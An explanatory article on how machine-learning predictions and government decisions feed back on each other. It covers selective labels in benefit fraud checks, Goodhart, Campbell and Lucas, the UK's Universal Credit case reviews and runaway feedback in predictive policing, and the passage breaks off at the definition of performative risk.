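# Feedback between machine learning predictions and policy decisions: how to find it, test it and oversee it

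## How predictions and policy come to shape each other

Predictive models are computer programs that estimate an unknown or future outcome from past records. Governments use them to help decide which claims to inspect, where to send police patrols, which families to help and which crises to prepare for. These decisions change what people do and which facts officials record. When a government later updates a model with the new records, the model's earlier outputs have already shaped some of the evidence, creating a feedback loop. Economists and sociologists described versions of this loop decades before governments began using machine learning.

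### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year and has staff to inspect 500. Half the claims come from people with regular wages and half from people with irregular earnings. In each half, 4 per cent of claims (200) are fraudulent, but the office does not know this. Inspectors have long distrusted claims from people with irregular earnings, so last year they examined 400 of those and only 100 from wage earners. They found 16 frauds in the first group and 4 in the second.

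The office now trains a model on last year's file. In training, a computer adjusts a formula until its outputs match the outcomes in past records as closely as possible. The recorded outcome is called the label, which here is "fraud found". The office cares about money paid out wrongly, but nobody can observe that across 10,000 claims, so "fraud found" serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The office also records every uninspected claim as "no fraud". The file therefore shows 16 frauds among 5,000 irregular earners and 4 among 5,000 wage earners, so the model scores irregular earners four times as high.

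Inspectors check the 500 highest-scoring claims, all from irregular earners, and find 20 frauds. At the end of the year the office retrains the model on newer data, which contain 20 frauds among irregular earners and none among wage earners. The office has caught as many frauds as it did before it had a model, yet its records now support the model's ranking. An office that trained only on inspected claims would have seen the true fraud rate of 4 per cent in both groups at the start. It would lose that advantage as soon as any rule, however sensible, sent all its inspectors to one group.

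This chain, from collecting data through training and scoring to an official decision, is a predictive pipeline. It can also go wrong because of distribution shift, which is a change in the population that a model was trained on or in the relationships within that population. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) separate shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's catchment area, from shifts caused by the model's own use.

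It can be hard to tell whether a company's own actions or outside changes caused a model's errors. In 2008, researchers at Google noticed that searches about flu tracked the illness's spread in a region, and the company built a model to estimate flu from those searches. By 2013 the model was overestimating flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped the project in 2015. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University attributes the failure to changes in how people searched, caused partly by Google's changes to its own product. Google released few details, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the error Google caused.

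### Two meanings of "closed"

In engineering, a closed loop feeds results back into a device so that the device can correct its errors. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A heater on a timer is an open loop, so it keeps heating a room that is already hot. In this sense, a government should want its models to be in a closed loop. Retraining on new outcomes should give a model the feedback that a thermometer gives a thermostat.

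Calling an organisation closed is a criticism, because it means the organisation takes in only information it has produced itself. A pipeline is closed in this sense when it is corrected only through data it helped to produce, and never through courts, staff, the people affected or outside events. The thermostat works because its thermometer gives a reading whether or not the heating is on. The benefits office has no equivalent, because it gets information only where a score has sent an inspector.

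The risk arises when an organisation keeps retraining its model but stops receiving evidence of its mistakes. This can happen through steps that seem sensible. For example, the office drops random inspections because they find little. It sends successful appeals to the legal department but doesn't add them to the training data. Inspectors stop reporting unusual cases because the form has no box for them. The office still retrains the model every year, so an engineer's diagram of the process would look the same. Benefit systems in Australia and the Netherlands left serious errors uncorrected for years while the people affected were objecting to them.

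In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the formal theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken the end state to an echo chamber. A model can be the best fit to the data its own use has generated, even though another model would do better if it were deployed. The invented office reaches that state after one year. If it inspects the top 500 scores again, it will find another 20 frauds among irregular earners and none elsewhere, and retraining will change nothing.

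*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating the problem as a technical search for an equilibrium and calls for continuous institutional engagement instead. The objection seems right as a warning that stability has limited value, since the office's loop has settled on a wrong answer. It is a weaker reason to ignore the mathematics, because an office still needs to know whether its errors are growing.

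### Single cases, programmes and state policy

A model's outputs can affect one person's case, how a programme spends its resources, or the rules and strategy of a whole state. In a single case, they can affect whether a claim is inspected or what interest rate a loan carries. Across a programme, the outputs together guide where staff and money go. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then direct resources to them. The districts want their predictions to change the outcome, which makes the model harder to train and evaluate.

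A forecast can lead a state to change a law, a budget or a national strategy, as epidemic models did in 2020. Governments kept changing their measures against COVID-19, and those measures affected how many people fell ill. Policy also affected the models' input data, because it determined how many tests were available and who could get one. CSET observed at the time that most of the models that worked forecast only five days ahead.

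A benefits office has more evidence to work with than a state does, because it sees thousands of outcomes a year and can compare claimants whom it treated differently, while a state has only one epidemic or one economy at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a related contrast between macroeconomics, where a single central forecast changes the course of events, and machine learning, where many individual predictions each change somebody's behaviour and the effects add up.

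Errors can also pass from one level of government to the next. Suppose a minister reads that every fraud the office found last year involved irregular earnings. The ministry moves inspectors away from other work, and parliament then passes stricter reporting rules for irregular earners. Some honest claimants miss the new deadlines, and the office records the breaches. A better scoring formula would no longer undo the damage, because the original mistake is now part of the law under which the office collects its data.

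### Predictions that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined the prophecy as an initially false belief that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. He also applied the idea to states. Two governments convinced that war is inevitable answer each other's "defensive" moves with their own, and the resulting stockpiles help to bring the war about.

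Such predictions are hard to catch because they come true. Anyone who had forecast the bank's collapse could cite the collapse as evidence. Merton separated cause from effect in a case from American labour history. White trade unionists said that they excluded Black workers because Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that exclusion had left those workers with few other jobs, and he noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. An official using a model can similarly ask whether the predicted outcome would still occur if the office stopped acting on the prediction.

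A self-defeating prediction leads people to act in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon need readmission. The hospital gives follow-up care to a patient with a high score, the care works, and the patient stays at home, so the prediction looks wrong in the records. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without noting who received the extra care, the new model may rate such patients as low risk, and the hospital would then withdraw the care that kept them well.

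The benefits office fits neither description exactly, because its scores affect which frauds enter the record, not whether people commit fraud. The file looks the same as it would if the model had been right, but the office could learn the truth by inspecting some low-scoring claims. That remedy would not work in the bank's case, because the bank really had failed and the record was accurate.

Scholars have long disputed whether forecasters can account for their own influence. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. But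 the forecaster has to know how people will respond in order to find such a forecast.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three statements from the mid-1970s concern that response. The earliest came from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart said that any steady pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

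In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, so that they can claim to have met it. Popular versions leave this point out. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

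Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, suppose that a statistician trains a model on honestly reported data and then applies it to people who can falsify their reports at a cost. For example, if a score rises by 2 points for each unit of a reported attribute, and overstating by *a* units costs a person the equivalent of 2*a*² points, the net gain is 2*a* − 2*a*², which is largest when *a* is one half. Everyone therefore overstates by half a unit, which raises their score by 1 point at a cost of half a point. A statistician who foresees this can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 1 point from every score. But an honest person would then score a point too low, so everyone keeps overstating, at the same cost, just to receive an accurate score. The correction also requires the statistician to know the cost of manipulation, which few public offices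 would.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programmes, made a broader claim in 1976. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it, and the more its use damages the activity it should track. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Officers could raise it by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These practices falsified the statistic and made justice worse. Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also noted that an outside evaluator had exposed a scheme in Texarkana in which contractors, whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, taught the answers to the test. He wanted such outside checks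 to become permanent.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to data from one policy cannot show what a different policy would do, because people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A firm that sees its own price rise cannot tell at once whether its product has become more valuable or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. Suppose output rises half a per cent above trend for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what firms expected. If they expect 2 per cent and inflation reaches 4 per cent, output will be 1 per cent above trend, and years of such data will show a dependable relationship between inflation and output. But if a government relies on that relationship and aims for 4 per cent inflation every year,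 firms will come to expect 4 per cent and the extra output will disappear.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. He noted that forecasters often refitted their equations and adjusted them for recent errors, and he argued that the resulting accuracy was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The same applies to a government model that is retrained often. Good accuracy last month shows that the model fits recent behaviour under the present rules, but not how people will behave under different ones. Lucas thought that governments could hope to forecast how people would respond to a policy change only if they made the change as a settled, publicly understood rule.

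These differences affect what an audit of the benefits office could detect. Suppose its managers promise the ministry a monthly number of detected frauds, because that number used to rise and fall with the money saved. Goodhart's law implies that the link between the count and the savings will weaken. By Campbell's argument, the work itself will also deteriorate, as inspectors write up honest mistakes as fraud and avoid difficult cases. Lucas's argument applies even without a target or bad faith. If a new law lets claimants keep more of what they earn, they will sensibly work different hours and report different incomes, and a model trained under the old law will assess them wrongly. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about drivers who congest a route because a navigation service predicted it would be fastest, without trying to manipulate anything. An audit for falsified records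 could catch the inspectors, but it would find nothing wrong with the claimants' files, because every entry would be true.

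## Tracing where a system's outputs return as its inputs

Every entry in a file can be true and still be influenced by an earlier score, so an auditor looking for a feedback loop has to find out where each entry came from. The auditor needs a list of the data fields and someone who knows how the office works day to day.

### Drawing the loop

The list should cover the fields that go into the score, the label, and any field that decides which cases reach the model at all. Beside each one the auditor writes who or what produced it, then marks whether a past score could have changed the entry, and by what route. The last column holds the delay, from the day of the score to the day a model next uses the entry. For the invented benefits office, part of the list might look like this:

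| Field | Produced by | Could a past score have changed it? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Civil register | No | None |
| Declared earnings | Claimant | Yes, if claimants learn which patterns bring an inspector | Months or years |
| Number of past inspections | The office's case system | Yes, directly | Days |
| Unpaid debts | Credit agency | Yes, if a score led the office to suspend a payment | Months |
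| Missed reporting deadlines | A computer rule that applies the new law | Yes, through the fraud figures that led to the law | Years |
| "Fraud found" (the label) | Inspector | Yes, because a score sent the inspector | Until the next retraining |

The credit agency's entry is easy to miss because it comes from outside the office. If the office suspends a payment and the claimant then misses a loan instalment, the debt can appear in the agency's data months later and look like independent evidence of risk. If nobody knows whether a score could have changed a field, the auditor should mark that field "unknown" and treat it as a possible route until somebody rules it out.

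Delays determine how long a test has to run. Suppose the office scores a claim in March, an inspector reports fraud in June, and the office retrains the model the following January. The score's effects take ten months to reach the model, so a six-month pilot would end before one full cycle. If a tribunal overturns the fraud finding on appeal that May, the new model has already trained on the wrong label. The error stays in the model until at least the next January, and longer if nobody corrects the file.

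### Where a decision can re-enter the pipeline

Each "yes" in the list becomes an arrow on a diagram, from the decision back to whatever it changed. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort loops into five classes by where that arrow points. They checked the classes against 24 papers. They leave out only the step that calculates the score, because it just applies the current formula to a new case.

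| Class | What the decision changes | Government example | Sign for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | A public university admits few applicants from one group, and fewer of them apply the next year | The mix of applicants shifts while the mix of eligible people does not |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | Prison makes it harder to borrow afterwards, which raises the risk of reoffending | People with similar scores but different decisions drift apart in outside records, such as tax data |
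| Feature | The recorded description of a person | An inspection adds one to a "past inspections" count, which raises the next score | A field jumps straight after a decision although the person's life has not changed |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Food inspectors record violations only at the restaurants they visit | Labels are plentiful at high scores and missing at low ones |
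| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A tax office demands larger instalments from people it expects to default, and more of them default | Results worsen abruptly at the score where the treatment changes |

The classes call for different repairs. An office can correct a misleading inspection count by editing the file or dropping the field, but if its decision has made somebody poorer, the file is accurate and editing it won't undo the harm. Model loops and outcome loops are also easy to confuse. In the model loop, the restaurant had its violations before the inspector arrived, whereas in the outcome loop, the larger instalments cause some of the defaults. Pagan and colleagues add that an effect on outcomes forms a loop only if somebody uses those outcomes again, for instance in retraining. An office that adds every case to its training data, whatever it decided, has no model loop.

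People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial loop and treat it as a variant of the individual and feature loops. They cite a model in which an agency can inspect only some of its sites, and violations fall at the sites it inspects and rise at the others. A university that publishes its admission rule may get applicants who have studied harder and are better qualified, or who have only drilled for the test. An auditor would look for a change that starts when the rule becomes known, and for cases that cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold. To tell real improvement from drilling, the auditor needs a measure that applicants had no reason to prepare for, such as their second-year marks.

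An arrow on the diagram can mark a loop that does harm or one that corrects an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups. Users left if the platform recommended nothing to them, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed at that size. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and the feature loop removed the error because each round brought in accurate new information. The researchers chose starting conditions that would show each effect, so the results don't indicate how large it would be in a government office.

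### Selective labels

Of the five loops, the model loop is the one that inspection agencies can hardly avoid, because they record outcomes only for the cases they earlier chose to examine, a problem known as selective labels. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem across American regulation. A tax agency learns how much a return understates the tax owed only by auditing it. Employers see the work only of the people they hired, and police record crime mainly where they patrol.

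The benefits office cannot tell whether the 9,500 claims it did not inspect contain no frauds or thousands. Any accuracy figure it calculates from inspected claims holds only for claims like those.

Inspectors also act on information that is never recorded in the file. Suppose 1,000 claims look identical in the data, but 100 of the claimants gave evasive answers on the telephone. An inspector visits those 100 and finds 30 frauds. Another 18 frauds among the remaining 900 go undiscovered, so the true rate is 4.8 per cent. A model trained only on the inspected claims will estimate the rate at 30 per cent, about six times the true rate. If the office instead records the uninspected claims as honest, the model will estimate it at 3 per cent, which is too low. The file would not show which estimate is closer to the truth, even after another ten years of inspections chosen the same way.

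Random inspections let a benefits office estimate the true fraud rate, but the estimate is imprecise if there are few of them. Suppose the office sets aside 50 of its 500 annual inspections for claims drawn at random from the whole caseload. If the true fraud rate is 4 per cent, it would expect to find two frauds. About one year in eight it would find none, and managers could take that as proof that random checks are a waste of time. With 200 random inspections it would expect to find eight frauds, and its estimate would nearly always fall between 1.5 and 7 per cent.

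Those 200 inspections replace ones aimed at high scores, so the office will probably catch fewer frauds that year if its model is any good. Henderson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between using what an agency already knows and finding out more. An agency may miss a new kind of tax shelter if it explores too little, and it wastes staff time if it explores too much. They argue that agencies already strike this balance informally and would do better to set it openly, so that they can raise the random share when they suspect a problem.

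Random selection determines which cases get labels, not whether those labels are correct. If inspectors record honest mistakes as fraud, they will do so in the random sample too. Inspectors who see a high score may also search harder and find more, so the office should hide both the score and the reason for the visit from them.

### The Universal Credit test

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it, and in 2022 set up Targeted Case Reviews to check whether claims are correct. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* tells claimants that a review may find that the department is paying them too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. Staff had reviewed over 1 million claims by the end of March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

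IBTimes UK reported on 19 November 2026, in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Staff make their decisions after the model has selected claims, so those decisions don't affect the claims it passes over.

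Accounts differ on how the department chose claims before this test. A minister told Parliament in December 2024 that "algorithm driven risk scoring" played no part in selection, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that automation was helping to select people. A thread on a forum for welfare advisers, *‘There will always be a human intervention’ ... in targeted case reviews*, quotes a legal blog saying that a risk-based system assesses all claims older than six months and suggests a sample. The thread adds that DWP blacked out the relevant part of one of its data protection assessments.

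The department words its own statements narrowly. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. That reply is compatible with a test that picks claims for accuracy checks. Similarly, a fixed rule that selects every claim of a certain age is automation but not risk scoring. The minister's answer is harder to reconcile with the blog's account. For tracing, the important distinction is whether results change the selection, which happens when a department retrains a model but not when it applies a fixed rule.

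These facts document the path from score to review. Whether the path continues from the review back to the model is what an auditor would still have to ask:

- Does the model train on the outcomes of earlier reviews? CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, from the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, says that the reviews began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. A million reviews that started there are not a cross-section of claimants.
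- What is the label? It could be any error, an overpayment, suspected fraud or money saved, and each would send reviewers to different people.
- What does the file record when a claimant fails to send documents in time and loses the benefit? If it records an incorrect claim, the review may have produced the outcome it was looking for.
- Does the department also review some claims at random, and can reviewers tell which ones the model chose?
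- How long do appeals take to reach the training data, and what prompts retraining?

Interviews can help with the question about lost documents. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review and raises significant questions about whether the scheme can remain fair. Interviews on that scale can reveal how a correct claim might end during a review, but only the department's files can show how often this happens.

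DWP has answered some of these questions for an older model, which scores requests for an advance before a claimant's first payment. In its public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says it trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. It sends high-scoring requests to staff mixed with a randomly selected control group, and does not tell staff the score or that a model sent the case. It reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. It retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities.

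This is a good design, but DWP has withheld its description of the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the control cases are used for training or only for comparison. If they are used only for comparison, the department can measure the model's performance, but the model loop remains. DWP has also told MPs that staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which gives few positive labels compared with the 1.4 million advances it paid in 2024–25 alone. The control group also doesn't show the total amount of fraud. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, notes that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances. Its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million.

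The department has a better source for Universal Credit as a whole. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* describes a yearly exercise in which a separate team of trained staff reviews a random sample of cases. An auditor could run the new model over that sample and count the errors among the claims it scores low, without ordering any extra reviews. The sample for 2025–26 covers claims from July 2024 to August 2025, well before news of the test. Later samples will be harder to interpret because they will include claims that a review has already corrected.

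### Budgets and targets

The diagram by Pagan and colleagues runs from a person to a decision about that person. It omits the budget that pays for the decisions and the law that defines the label, although results can return through both. Targeted Case Reviews are an example that doesn't depend on AI. The department built up towards 5,930 full-time reviewers, including some contractor staff, aiming to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. In December 2025, officials told MPs that the Budget had funded another year of reviews and their extension to pension credit, a benefit for older people (hearing published by UK Parliament). A ministerial statement of May 2026 describes the pension credit reviews as "building on the success" of the existing ones (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

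A government should expand what works, so this loop is only as good as the evidence of success. Some of that evidence is itself a prediction. DWP describes the first £1 billion from the reviews as "expected" savings. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs he thought the reviews had initially "delivered" a return of £7 for each £1 spent. He later corrected this to say that the department had initially expected that return. An auditor should list the savings figure with the other fields and ask who produced it, from which cases, and how much of the money has been saved.

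A policy target can also influence the label used to train a model. The government has promised £14.6 billion of savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. If DWP trained its selection model on money saved, an underpaid claimant would count as a loss, and the model would select fewer such people for review. Later reviews would then find few underpayments, and a minister could reasonably but wrongly conclude that they were rare. The yearly random sample would reveal the mistake, because it also measures money that people are entitled to but do not receive.

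### Systems that define the problem

Peru's classification system, SISFOH, helps to decide who counts as poor. It gathers administrative data on households and sorts them into classes that determine who is eligible for social support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a case study of the system by Antonio Cordella of the London School of Economics and Francesco Gualdi of King's College London. They argue that AI does more than deliver an existing policy efficiently, because a government must first translate poverty into data, and that translation can change how officials define the problem, whom they regard as deserving and how they justify their choices to the public.

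Their argument describes a feedback loop if the government also judges the scale of poverty from the same classifications. A household that the system wrongly places above the poverty line then gets no support and is also missing from the figures that would justify a larger programme. An auditor can test for this by asking where the ministry's headline poverty number comes from. If it comes from an independent household survey, the ministry has a measure that doesn't depend on the system. One case study can establish that a mechanism is plausible, but not how common it is.

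AI tools can also filter the research that officials read before they write a policy. *Two Vocabularies, One Phenomenon* (2026) examines whether AI tools that search and summarise studies would find social research on falling fertility as easily as medical research. A search of titles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, returned 101,645 items for clinical terms such as "infertility" and "in vitro fertilization", and 3,646 for social terms such as "childlessness" and "fertility intentions". Automated tools built around journal articles handle books, chapters and dissertations badly, and these formats made up 15 per cent of the social items and 6 per cent of the clinical ones. ORCID identifiers, which link a work to its author, appeared on 58.3 per cent of the social items and 67.6 per cent of the clinical ones.

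The authors conclude that AI tools will systematically read too little of the social research and so tilt policy towards medical treatment and away from matters such as housing and care. They did not test any tool, and they say the effect on outputs still needs to be studied. Some of their figures count against their conclusion. Almost the same share of each literature passed all their checks for machine-readable records (5.6 per cent of the social items and 5.4 per cent of the clinical ones), and full text was more often available in repositories for the social items. The 28-fold gap in volume may also be overstated, because one of the clinical search terms was "fecundity", which biologists also use for fish and insects.

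The under-reading is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has yet measured it here. The loop is more speculative, because it would require a government to rely on such a summary, fund medical research as a result, and so enlarge the literature that the next summary draws on. A ministry could check for under-reading in an afternoon by asking its tool the same question in clinical and then in social language, and comparing the sources it returns.

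In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, under a plan for AI to track the effects of laws through large-scale data and regularly suggest amendments. This would create a feedback loop, because an amendment would change how people and agencies behave, and so change the data behind the next suggestion. The announcement establishes only an intention. To show that the loop was running, an auditor would need an amendment that the system had proposed, the data behind it, a record of what officials changed before they adopted it, and a later proposal that drew on the results. That later proposal could come several years after the amendment, and by then the amended law might also have changed what agencies record.

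## Calculating whether the loop settles or runs away

A diagram of a feedback loop shows how an error can return to the data. The error might then fade, settle at a fixed size or keep growing. An office that knows roughly how much its decisions affect its records can often calculate which to expect. Researchers have studied this closely in policing, where officers discover some crimes only because they happen to be nearby.

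### The Oakland study

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac avoided the problem of selective labels by estimating drug use in Oakland, California, from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly, but the police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

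Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and assumes that each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. If police had followed its daily forecasts in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

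That result involves no loop, because the forecasts did not change the data. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in the places the algorithm targeted, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm gave an increasingly high probability that most crime happened in the places it had already targeted. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra recorded crimes, but it does not measure how many more crimes officers find, because Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 per cent.

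The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. Lum explained in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified terms. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but in making it the company accepts that the loop is a danger wherever police choose which offences to look for.

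### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, simplified the problem so that it can be solved on paper. A single officer covers two areas, and the goal is to divide patrols between them in proportion to crime. An urn holds red balls for the first area and black balls for the second. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the record of past crime and the chance that the officer visits the first area the next day.

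Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to the first area and 11 per cent of visits to the second. The first area should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6 per cent. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the officer adds an average of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 red balls a day and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 black ones. Red balls make up 47.6 per cent of these additions, which matches the share of patrols the first area should get.

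The trouble starts as the additions pull the share of red balls below a half, because the officer then visits the first area less often. When the urn is 47.6 per cent red, only 45.2 per cent of new balls are red. In general, if the share of red balls is *x*, their share among new balls is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)),

which is smaller than *x* for every value between 0 and 1. The share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at zero with probability 1. All patrols go to the second area, although it has only slightly more crime.

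The officer also learns nothing useful if the two areas have equal crime rates. The final split of patrols is then random, and its average equals the starting split. If the urn begins with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, an average of 60 per cent of patrols will go to the first area, however long the process runs. If the officer tossed a fair coin each morning instead of drawing from the urn, the records would converge on the true rates.

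The proof doesn't show how long the process takes to reach its end state. Ignoring chance variation, with 50 balls of each colour at the start and rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the share of red balls would take about 4,000 years of daily patrols to fall from a half to a third. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, it would take about three and a half years. So over any period that matters to a police force, a small difference in crime leaves the original split almost unchanged, while a large one can produce a visible runaway. A system that discards old records changes faster because each new incident makes up a larger share of the records it keeps.

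### Adding residents' reports

Police data also include calls from residents, which come in wherever the officer is. Suppose that reports and police discoveries each have a weight of one half, and that residents report crime at the same 10 and 11 per cent rates. Reports then add an average of 0.05 red balls and 0.055 black ones every day. The officer's discoveries add 0.05*x* red balls and 0.055(1 − *x*) black ones. The urn settles when the share of red among all these additions equals the share already in it:

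(0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.16 − 0.005*x*) = *x*

This simplifies to *x*² − 22*x* + 10 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or 0.464. The first area gets 46.4 per cent of patrols, but its proportionate share would be 47.6 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues give a general equation for other cases:

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κλ]

λ is the proportionate share, 0.476 in the example. κ is the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted difference between the two discovery rates, so in the example κ = 0.105 ÷ 0.005 = 21. A simpler approximation in the paper would give 45.5 per cent and nearly double the apparent error.

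Including reports stops the loop from running away but leaves a small, permanent error, which grows with the difference between the areas' crime rates. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the first area gets 26.8 per cent of patrols instead of 33.3 per cent. Ensign and colleagues point out that the loop does little harm when areas have similar crime rates, but a forecast is then of little use anyway.

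They also ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. The urn started with 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second, matching police records. Estimated drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area's correct share was 56.7 per cent. To imitate a system that trains on recent data, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. When the simulation used only police discoveries, the first area's share rose to 100 per cent over 1,000 days. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the general equation gives a share of about 60 per cent.

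In 300 simulated years, PredPol's own algorithm did not converge on the correct division of patrols between the same two areas, and its results varied widely from run to run. The urn model therefore helps explain why such software goes wrong, but it does not predict exactly how the division of patrols will change over time.

### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the incidents police discover before the algorithm trains on them. The more heavily police patrolled an area, the less likely the system is to keep an incident they discovered there. With two areas, the chance of keeping an incident equals the other area's share of patrols.

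Suppose police spend 900 days in the first area and 100 in the second, and find a crime on 10 per cent of days in each. They record 90 incidents in the first area and 10 in the second. The system keeps 10 per cent of the 90 and 90 per cent of the 10, which leaves nine from each. If the second area had twice as much crime, police would find 20 incidents there and the system would keep 18, preserving the two-to-one ratio.

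This throws away most of the data. An office can instead keep every incident and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. Each incident in the second area then counts as ten, so one chance discovery there can change the estimate a lot. Neither method works for an area that police have stopped visiting, because patrols record no incidents there to reweight.

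In the simulations, the filter brought the urn to the correct shares. PredPol's forecasts also moved to around the correct ratio but remained noisy. A police force could use the filter without access to the software's internal workings, because the filter changes only the input data.

The correction assumes that police discover crime, and residents report it, at the rate at which it occurs. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solutions may fail when this assumption is false. If officers in the first area search more people and record twice as many offences per visit, they will log 180 incidents. The filter will keep 18, and the area will appear to have twice as much crime as its neighbour. Residents' reports can mislead too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá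 that used only victims' reports. Its models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, whatever the actual level of crime.

### When predictions change the outcome

The urn is a model loop, because patrols never change how much crime there is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) is the standard mathematical treatment of predictions that do change outcomes.

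Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a single case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* drawn from D(θ)

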